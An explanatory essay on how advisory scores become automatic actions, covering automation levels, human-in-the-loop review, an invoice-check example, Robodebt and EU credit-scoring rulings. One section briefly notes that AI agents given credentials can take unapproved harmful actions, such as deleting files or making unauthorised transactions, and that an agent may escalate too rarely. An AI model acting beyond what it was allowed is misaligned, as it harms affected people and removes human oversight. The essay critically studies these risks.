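# How AI advice becomes automatic action, and where human review can be kept

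## What separates advice from action

Decision-support systems are computer programs that give a person a score, a warning, a ranking or a recommendation and leave the decision to them. Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and online platforms use them. In some organisations, the output now triggers the action automatically, or a person still approves each action but no longer examines it. Either can happen without any change to the model.

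Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to give every seller a fraud score from 0 to 100. Each morning an analyst opens the highest-scoring accounts, reads their sales history and decides whether to freeze payouts. Before Christmas the list grows too long for one analyst, so an engineer leaves the model unchanged but connects its score to the payments system, so that a seller who scores above 90 loses access to payouts after four hours unless the analyst cancels the freeze. In January a bicycle dealer changes banks, sells forty bicycles in a weekend and scores 93. Her payouts stop on Saturday night, and the analyst isn't back until Monday.

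### The path from output to action

Seven points lie on the path that led to the dealer's frozen payouts:

data → model output → decision rule → human review → credential → action → appeal

The data are the dealer's sales records and bank details. The model turns them into a score of 93. This is an *advisory output*, meaning a score, flag, ranking or recommendation that informs a person's decision. A *decision rule* is a condition in software that turns an output into an action, here "freeze if the score is above 90". The freeze is a *consequential action*, meaning a change in the world that matters to someone, such as a refused loan or a deleted database. An appeal comes after the action, so even if the dealer wins, she can't pay her suppliers in the meantime. Real systems often lack one of these points or arrange them differently. For instance, a decision rule can select cases for a person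 to review, or it can replace the review.

The fraud model and the payments system are separate programs. An *integration* is the software connection that lets one pass data or commands to the other, usually through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. The payments API might accept one request to show an account's balance and another to freeze the account. A program that can only look up balances has read access. To freeze the account, it needs *write access*, which is permission to change data or trigger actions. Before carrying out a request, the payments system checks a *credential*, which is a key, token or account that proves a program or person is allowed to act. The payments system is a *downstream system*, meaning any system that receives and uses a model's output.

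In November the fraud software had no credential with write access to payments, so a score of 93 had no effect until the analyst logged in and pressed a button. The engineer later turned that advice into automatic action by adding a rule and a credential.

Every freeze passes through the payments API, whoever requests it, which makes the API a *chokepoint*, a point that every action of a given kind must pass. A *human checkpoint* is a chokepoint where the action waits until a person has decided. The analyst's login served as one in November, but a checkpoint doesn't guarantee *meaningful review*. That requires a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and an analyst with 300 accounts to clear before lunch has the authority but not enough time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection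 supervisor (EDPS), similarly counts oversight as meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions, and not when it is a procedural formality. One rough measure is the *override rate*, the share of a system's proposals that reviewers reject or change.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between person and computer long before machine learning became common. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces their version. The table below paraphrases that version and illustrates it with the marketplace.

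| Level | What the computer does | The marketplace at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The analyst searches the sales records alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists all accounts and all possible measures |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shows the twenty highest scores |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends freezing one seller |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The freeze waits for the analyst's click |
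| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The freeze happens after four hours unless the analyst cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The analyst gets a notice of each freeze |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The analyst can look up past freezes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | Software selects which freezes to report |
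| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Freezes happen and nobody hears of them |

The marketplace went from level 3 to level 6 in one afternoon.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The marketplace had automated the first two from the start. Even in November, the analyst saw only the sellers the model had placed near the top, so a fraudster with a score of 20 never came up for review. A system can therefore leave the decision to a person after software has chosen most of what that person will consider.

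In software, levels 5 and 6 differ by a single setting, which determines what happens when nobody answers. If forty sellers score above 90 on a weekday, the analyst might review twenty-five and find that five are honest. If freezes need approval, twenty sellers lose their payouts, and the fifteen the analyst didn't reach keep trading, some of whom may be fraudsters. If freezes go ahead unless vetoed, thirty-five sellers lose their payouts, fifteen of them without any review. Over a weekend with no analyst, none of the forty would lose their payouts under the first setting, and all of them would under the second. The two settings give identical results when the analyst reviews every case in time, so a trial run with a full team would not reveal the difference.

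Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that moving from required approval to a veto window changes the kind of role a person has, whereas the scale presents it as one more increment. They call an approval requirement a "gate" and a veto window a "switch". An older five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris, which Gawron also summarises, makes the same division between levels. The human "concurs" at one level and can only veto at the next.

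### In, on and out of the loop

A system in which a person decides whether advice becomes action is usually called "human in the loop", but people use the phrase for many arrangements. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise the use of force, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) shows that set-ups under this one name can produce very different outcomes. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many of them should be called "AI-in-the-loop", because a person makes the decision and the software only assists. On that usage the marketplace in November had no human in the loop, though most people would not describe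 it that way.

Baum and Laux propose a causal test, which is easier to apply. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. A person is *out of the loop* for a single action when nobody can step in before it takes effect. A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, so the label describes a person's position in the process, not how well they review.

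Whether a reviewer can stop an action depends on when the review happens. Baum and Laux also count periodic audits as a form of being on the loop, since an auditor can correct how the system behaves next week. But a weekly audit doesn't help the bicycle dealer, because the auditor is out of the loop for her freeze. By contrast, a clerk who checks a batch of payments the night before they go out can still stop each one. People can also exert control in advance by limiting what the system may do, such as by setting a maximum sum it may freeze, and revising those limits as results come in.

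One system can combine all of these. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses routes that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person may be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand. Asking whether a human is in the loop is therefore useful only for one kind of action at a time, not for the car as a whole.

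### Three routes from advice to action

**A person stays in the process but follows the output.** The software doesn't change, but the process becomes what Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls "quasi-automation", in which people only rubber-stamp an otherwise fully automated process. The usual explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

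Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that officers defer to a tool, since they would also agree often with one that was usually right. Their behaviour when the tool was wrong would help distinguish the two explanations. Even without that evidence, the EDPS advises organisations to presume automation where operators rely heavily on recommendations, and to put effective oversight in place as if the system ran alone.

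**A decision rule replaces the person**, as happened at the marketplace. The rule can be simple. The EDPS counts even systems that run on fixed rules, with no AI in them, as automated decision-making. One advantage of a rule like "Freeze above 90" is that a manager can read it, dispute it, and test it against last year's accounts.

**An agent receives the credentials to act.** An *AI agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. The model produces only text, and some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request for the software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. An agent that handles complaints for the marketplace might read a buyer's message, look up the order and issue a tool call to freeze the seller. The software then attaches the credential and sends the request to the payments API.

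An AI model's advice can become action without a fixed rule such as "freeze above 90". The owner grants the model a range of possible actions, and the model chooses among them as it works. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly and without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. The harmful actions they collect from earlier work include deleting files, making unauthorised financial transactions and publishing private data. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* observes that authority over the decision starts to move towards agents as they gain the ability to act. This happens even where the organisation still describes the agent as an assistant.

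Developers can put a person back on this path with a rule about when the agent must stop and ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

The agent hands over to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds the amount it may spend without approval. With a threshold of 0.9 and a limit of £50, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.95 would pay a £30 refund by itself and refer an £80 one to a person (assuming refunds are not on the list). The cost test is easy to enforce, but the confidence test depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and an agent that overestimates its chance of success will hand over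 too rarely.

The routes also combine when an agent holds the credentials to act and its user follows its output. This can happen even when the agent asks for approval as it works, as many do. Users who face a long run of requests may develop *approval fatigue*, paying less attention to each new request. A user can often also grant a *standing permission*, one approval that covers later actions of the same kind.

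### Drift and deliberate automation

Some organisations plan to remove the human review step. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". Someone has to draw up such a plan, so colleagues can ask them what evidence would justify each release.

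Quiet drift has no such moment. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue that designers too often automate decisions they meant to support, because the tool does the analysis and leaves its user to make sense of a finished recommendation. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, and another version of it occurred at the marketplace, where nobody removed a fix for the Christmas rush when January came.

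Automation can be chosen deliberately and still be bad. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades according to each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Still, organisations often have good reasons to act on advice without human review. Emergency braking is useless if it has to wait for approval. A more common reason is volume. A bank that handles two million payments a day and flags 0.5% of them has 10,000 alerts to clear daily, and at five minutes each that is full-time work for over a hundred people. A rule also treats the same data the same way every time, which human reviewers may not, though it will repeat mistakes just as consistently. Holmberg and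 colleagues acknowledge that high automation can be both acceptable and beneficial where stakes are low or time is short.

Accuracy is the reason for removing human review that is hardest to rebut. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it works. If the model is right more often than the reviewer, and the reviewer cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, overrides will on average make the decisions worse. The EDPS, drawing on work by Crootof and colleagues, warns that review in hybrid systems can also add human delay and bias without adding much judgement.

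The marketplace might well have chosen the same rule if it had decided openly. But someone would have had to take responsibility for the figure of 90, test it on last year's accounts and count the honest sellers it would have frozen. They would probably also have asked who was working on Saturday night.

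## How the review step is removed

The marketplace lost its review step in one afternoon, when an engineer added a rule and a credential. An organisation can also lose its review step over a year or two, as different people make small changes for sensible reasons. Nobody decides to remove the reviewer, and staff may not notice until someone outside the organisation complains.

### Five changes to an invoice check

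A bus company receives 200 supplier invoices a day. One clerk reads each of them for about two minutes and approves it for payment, which fills most of her working day. After the company pays a forged invoice, it buys software that gives every invoice a fraud score from 0 to 100. Over the next eighteen months, the company puts the score to use in five steps.

| Change | Who wanted it, and why | What the clerk still does |
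|---|---|---|
| 1. The software emails the score to the clerk | The finance manager, after the forgery | Reads all 200 invoices, with the score as a hint |
| 2. The score moves to a dashboard, in red, amber or green | The clerk, who was getting 200 emails a day | Reads all 200, but sees the colour first |
| 3. The dashboard sorts the queue by score | The clerk again, to start with the riskiest | Studies the top 20 and approves the other 180 together |
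| 4. The software holds any payment that scores above 80 | An accountant, so that nothing risky goes out while the clerk is away | Releases the holds she thinks are mistaken |
| 5. The software blocks the supplier through the procurement system's API | The head of procurement, to stop a fraudster sending a second invoice | Asks procurement to lift the block |

The fourth change took the decision to withhold payment away from the clerk. Until then, a supplier went unpaid only if she set its invoice aside. Afterwards the software withheld the payment by default and she could only release it, so in Baum and Laux's terms she had moved from in the loop to on the loop. The fifth change introduced a larger consequence, a block that stops all of a supplier's open invoices and any new orders. The clerk can't lift the block because she has no write access to the procurement system.

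The fourth change looked minor at the time. About thirty invoices a week scored above 80, and the clerk was already setting aside nine in ten of them, so the rule changed the result for about three. She would have paid those three because she had information the model didn't have, for example that the supplier had phoned about its new bank account. The accountant described the hold as a pause and pointed out that the clerk would still make the final decision.

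The company also compared each proposal with its process at the time, never with its original one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the same pattern in software security, where every move from assistance towards full autonomy looks like a modest extension of the one before. Some organisations plan such moves, as Google did when its data-centre operators went from receiving cooling recommendations to supervising a system that applied them.

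The second and third changes weakened the review without removing any decision. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so a clerk who sees the colour first is less likely to catch the model's mistakes. After the third change, 180 low-scoring invoices a day went through on one click. A forgery with a score of 15 could therefore go through unread well before the software withheld its first payment.

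### Devices that turn a score into an action

The accountant didn't need a programmer for the fourth change. Many companies run their approvals in a *workflow engine*, software that moves a case from one step to the next according to conditions that staff enter in a form. Entering a rule such as "If score is above 80, set status to hold" takes a minute. A cut-off like this discards much of what the model produced, because scores of 81 and 99 lead to the same action. It also separates an 80 from an 81, even though the model may not be accurate enough to distinguish them.

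The fifth change used an *event trigger*. When the fraud software assigns a score, it publishes a short message, and any program that subscribes to these messages can react at once. A weekly report has no effect until somebody opens it, but a trigger doesn't wait for a person. Triggers also form chains. Blocking a supplier might cancel an order for brake parts, which might take a bus out of next week's timetable. Each team tests its own connection, so it's easy for the whole chain to go untested.

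*Bulk approval* lets a reviewer approve many items with one click. If the clerk approves 180 invoices this way at 16:55, the audit record contains 180 approvals under her name, in the same format as the twenty she studied. An auditor who only counts approvals will conclude that a person reviewed every invoice. An auditor who also checks the timestamps would see that she approved all 180 at once.

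The marketplace's four-hour limit was a *timeout* that counted the analyst's silence as consent, although a silent reviewer may be ill or may never have seen the message. Timeouts can also hide a shortage of staff. If a larger firm has sixty cases a day and a reviewer who can handle forty, a queue without a timeout grows by twenty a day. After twenty working days, 400 cases are waiting, and a manager will have to deal with them. With a timeout, the twenty extra cases leave the queue each day as if someone had finished them.

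The vendor chooses the default settings. If the hold rule is switched on by default with a cut-off of 80, a customer who never opens the settings page adopts that rule without deciding to. The vendor may have picked 80 from the pooled records of all its customers, whose suppliers and fraud rates could be quite unlike a bus company's. A default can also protect review, for instance by keeping the rule off until the customer enters a cut-off and names the person who will handle the holds.

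### Undeclared consumers

The fraud team knows about the hold rule, but the owner of a model may not know how its output is used. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes *undeclared consumers*, which are systems that take a model's output as input without the owner's knowledge. They can arise whenever a model's predictions go into files or logs that other teams can read. According to the paper, engineers under deadline pressure will naturally use the most convenient signal at hand. Sculley, Holt and colleagues all worked at Google and were writing from experience with live systems, but they don't estimate how common the problem is.

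At the bus company, the fraud software writes its invoice scores to a shared table every night. An analyst in procurement has until Friday to shorten a list of bidders for a maintenance contract. He finds the table and writes a script that drops every bidder whose past invoices have an average score above 40. The company bought the software to pick out invoices for a second look, but its scores now determine who can compete for work, without the fraud team's knowledge.

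The arrangement becomes more dangerous when the owner improves the model. Suppose the vendor fixes a fault that had made all scores about ten points too low. The fraud team raises its cut-off from 80 to 90, so it holds as many payments as before. But nobody tells the analyst, whose script still drops bidders that score above 40. A firm that averaged 35 last month now averages 45 and disappears from the list. Sculley and colleagues warn that correcting a badly calibrated signal can disrupt a system that had adapted to the old errors.

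They also criticise the habit of passing predictions on as bare numbers. They argue that in a robust system, a prediction would carry information about the model that produced it and how others should use it. The analyst saw only a column headed "score". He couldn't tell that the figures described single invoices, or that the vendor had never tested them on bidders. If the fraud team had restricted access to the table, he would have had to ask for it. Because they didn't, their best chance of finding him is to check who has been reading the table.

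### What review costs, and who pays for errors

None of these devices explains why an organisation would want to do without the reviewer. Often the reason is money. A finance director might reason that review of a given kind of case is not worth paying for when

$$c > p\,d\,L$$

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing one case, *p* the probability that the automatic action is wrong, *d* the probability that the reviewer catches the error, and *L* the loss from an uncaught error. Suppose reviewing a block takes ten minutes of the clerk's time, which costs £6. Suppose also that 30% of blocks fall on honest suppliers, that she would catch 80% of those, and that each wrongful block costs the company £20 in phone calls and paperwork. The expected saving from review is 0.3 × 0.8 × £20, or £4.80, which is less than the £6 it costs, so on these figures the company should drop the review.

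The supplier's own loss appears nowhere in that sum. If *L* splits into a loss inside the company and a loss outside it, there is a range in which

$$p\,d\,L_{\text{in}} < c < p\,d\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{out}})$$

and review is worth its cost overall but not to the company that would pay for it. If a wrongful block costs the supplier £900 in overdraft charges and lost orders, the right-hand side comes to £220.80, about 37 times the cost of the review. The company may feel some of this later, when good suppliers leave or sue. But a welfare claimant, or a small supplier with one large customer, can't easily go elsewhere.

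So far the reviewer only ever catches errors. A real one also makes them, for instance by lifting a block on an actual fraudster. If she does this with probability *f* and it costs the company *M*, the benefit of review falls to

$$p\,d\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{out}}) - (1-p)\,f\,M$$

With *f* at 5% and *M* at £4,000, her mistakes cost £140 per case on average. This reduces the benefit from £220.80 to £80.80, still well above £6. If she lifts 10% of justified blocks, her mistakes cost £280 and review does more harm than good, even when the suppliers' losses are counted. The second case is plausible. Meyer (2024) reports in *Doing AI* a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than the better of the two alone, and that less knowledgeable users with an aid can do worse than the aid would by itself.

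Other costs are harder to put into the formula. Many errors can happen at once. For example, a faulty update might block 150 suppliers in one night and leave the buses without parts, which no single wrongful block would do. The company also learns about wrongful blocks mainly from suppliers who complain, so it underestimates *p* when others give up without complaining.

Cost is only one of four grounds that Meyer lists for giving a task to a person or a machine. The others are the law, which of the two does the task better, and the needs of the people involved, such as confidence in the decision. Meyer does not say how much efficiency is worth giving up to have a person look at every case. Few organisations can look up the answer, since a review he cites found 1,836 papers on decision-support systems in hospitals, and only nine dealt with the cost of implementing one.

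### Staff, vendors and settings

If the promised savings are salaries, employers tend to cut posts soon after the software works. Suppose the bus company moves its clerk to half-time after the fourth change. It now relies on the automation to manage with fewer staff hours. When the company later finds too many wrongful blocks and wants a person to check each one, nobody has the time, and a manager has to justify a new post instead of keeping an old one. The clerk may also have been the only person who knew which suppliers had recently changed banks.

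The vendor and the customer can each say the other is responsible. The vendor can argue that it only supplies a score and that customers decide what to do with it, as Workday has argued about its hiring software. The customer can reply that it used the product as installed. The vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, and the customer knows what happens to a supplier who scores 81. Unless they share this information, neither can work out how many honest suppliers the rule will block.

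An organisation that assesses risk only when it buys a system or replaces a model will not assess a change on a settings page, such as lowering the threshold for a block from 80 to 70, though this might triple the number of blocks. Sculley and colleagues observed that researchers and engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought and see no need to test it. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of code, and any of them can contain a mistake. Neglected code carries a similar risk. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly.

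When a block turns out to be wrong, the company will probably go first to the clerk, whose name is on the case. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this position, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the system and the organisation behind it. This gives a company a reason to keep a reviewer signing off on cases after it has taken away the time and authority she needs to review them.

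Blame also changes how the clerk reviews. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, explains that departing from an algorithm's suggestion can seem risky to the reviewer when responsibility would otherwise rest with the algorithm. Very short deliberation times also discourage overrides. The clerk has to explain herself if she releases a payment on a forged invoice, but probably not if she leaves an honest supplier on hold. Her safest course is to release very little, and the company may then take her low override rate as evidence that the model is accurate.

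### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined many of these causes. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to claim back welfare payments that it believed people had received in error. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the scheme, documented it in unusual detail in a July 2023 report, and the Tasmanian Times reprinted the overview chapter in *Report* (2023).

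Before the scheme, a mismatch between tax records and a person's declared income was only a reason to investigate. According to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, 2017), written by staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department had followed up such mismatches since 1991 and could manage about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer checked the file and asked the person for payslips. If that failed, the officer could use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The records had to cover each fortnight, because Australian law sets benefits by fortnightly income. Officers could spread a year's earnings evenly over the period only after trying every other means, and the department warned in its guidelines that the resulting debt could be too high or too low.

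The online version, fully in use from September 2016, reversed that order. The department now sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously investigated in a year, asking people to go online and explain the mismatch. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the software averaged the earnings over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It then raised a debt wherever the average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

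If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, her earnings would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would therefore count A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would treat the benefits she needed then as an overpayment.

When someone did not reply, the department used their averaged income by default, much like a timeout. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, since the debts could date back five years or more, and the department had left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

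The steps after a debt was issued were largely automatic too. A person still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department's system began withholding money, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department could also order banks and the tax office to hand over a debtor's money, and its computers generated the vast majority of those orders. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that the department had issued debts based on incorrect data with no review. Officers still worked on the scheme, but a whistle-blower reported in January 2017 that they were not allowed to check the results against evidence that people or employers had already supplied.

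Averaging was an old method, but the department had turned it from a last resort into the default, much as the bus company's fourth change turned a clerk's choice into a rule. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and promised no change to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments, which the commission called false. Meers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method of calculation was the same as before, and that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. They did, however, identify making averaging the default as the decision on which the system's efficiency and scale depended. The commission later found that two government departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office during its investigation.

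The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package whose main item was Robodebt. Consistent with the cost inequality, the savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases. The work of checking moved to the recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. When the website failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the savings never reached the forecast.

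Responsibility was also divided. The tax office supplied the income data, the Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was in charge of policy. A tax official told the commission that his office had taken no specific steps to check that every use of its data was lawful.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 pilot indicated that about 60% of planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about the errors in December 2016. Tribunal members set aside debts because an average could not prove that a person owed anything. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging, so the appeals gave little protection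 to the next person. Carrying on was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also found averaging impermissible, but the department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised.

Two court cases stopped the scheme. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. It later wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them.

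In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while the 2015 proposal was being prepared. In June, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. By September, the government was preparing laws to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

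Simple rules did all of this, not machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of a rigid set of business rules that would stay in place until a person changed them. A more sophisticated model would have helped little, because an annual total doesn't show in which fortnights someone earned the money. A rule that raises a debt when someone doesn't reply works the same way whether the figure comes from simple division or a neural network.

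In one respect, its simplicity made Robodebt easier to expose. Although the debt notices didn't explain the calculation, anyone who learned how it worked and had their payslips could show that the result was wrong. Someone given a score by a machine-learning model has no such simple calculation to redo. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) expected that more complex AI could have even more disastrous effects, because of its speed and scale and because the source of a failure would be harder to find. It also thought that automation could serve the public well if governments did it properly. Its 57 recommendations included calls for a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, publication of the business rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

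In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law professor Terry Carney argues that reforms of this kind better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes of the harm. A tribunal member had relied on Carney's criticism of averaging in 2018. Another Australian welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, gives his view some support. It penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that it is defect-ridden and almost entirely automated. The law requires discretion in individual cases, but the system allows almost none. The head of the department responsible has paused some of the payment cancellations.

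## Credit scores and financial alerts that settle the outcome

In the Robodebt scheme, the tax office supplied income data and another department used it to calculate debts. Consumer lending often divides the work between private companies in a similar way. A credit agency collects records of people's debts and payments, calculates a score for each person and sells it. When someone applies for a loan, the bank buys their score and compares it with a cut-off, usually without knowing how the agency calculated it.

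### How a probability becomes a refusal

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. It assigns her to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. In simplified terms, if 86% of the group paid what they owed, her score is 86%.

The bank chooses the cut-off. Suppose it earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *ℓ* on one that she doesn't. If she repays with probability *p*, lending makes money on average when

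$$p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

A bank that earns €500 on a good loan and loses €4,000 on a bad one breaks even when an applicant has an 88.9% chance of repaying, so it will turn down an applicant whose score gives her an 86% chance. A competitor that earns €800 on a good loan and loses the same amount on a bad one breaks even at 83.3% and would accept her. The agency therefore can't tell from the score alone whether it will lead to a refusal.

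### Whether the agency or the bank decides

A German bank refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only passed information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

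OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether SCHUFA was already making such a decision when it produced the score.

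The CJEU (2023) answered yes, provided that the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, and did not examine lending records itself. It set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

The court's other reason was that treating scoring as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection and let companies get around Article 22. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the law treated only the bank as making the decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA. She could demand it from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have it.

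Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, dispute the factual premise. They write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. They think commentators have overstated the judgment's reach, since it covers only scores that weigh heavily in the result. They are right about the limit, but a contract term is weak evidence of what lenders do. A bank can consider income, savings and job history for everyone above a cut-off score and still refuse everyone below it on the score alone.

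The court's test is awkward for the agency, as Verfassungsblog points out, because the same score may count as a decision when one bank buys it and only as information when another does. The agency must give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not yet know who will buy the score or how they will use it. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. An agency could ask its customers how often they refuse people at each score, but it would have to keep asking, because a customer can change its cut-off quickly.

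### What changed after the judgment

If scoring counts as an automated decision, it is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought the only available exception was authorisation by national law. Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act set conditions for using a score but did not cover producing one, so the court doubted that it was enough. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to settle the point, and added that SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring if the paragraph proved incompatible with EU law.

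In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that covered both the creation and the use of scores, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early. Boardman and Lölfing report that Hamburg's data protection authority argued the judgment could apply to AI-based decisions in general.

A second case, from Austria, concerned what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. A court had already ruled that she was entitled to information about the logic involved, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act because it considered that the company had complied. She challenged the refusal, and the court hearing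 the case asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states that the explanation must enable the person assessed to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied and show which of her data it used. Giving her a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests.

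Such an explanation would help someone whose file contains another person's unpaid bill. It would do less for someone whose data are correct but whose circumstances the score leaves out, such as a borrower who missed two payments while she was in hospital. For her, the useful safeguard is a member of staff who can read the file and approve the loan despite the score.

### Ten thousand applications without staff

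Suppose the bank with the 88.9% cut-off receives 10,000 applications a month. It accepts 7,000 automatically. The other 3,000 fall below the cut-off, and staff look at each one before the refusal goes out. They reverse 1% of the refusals, so 30 more people get a loan.

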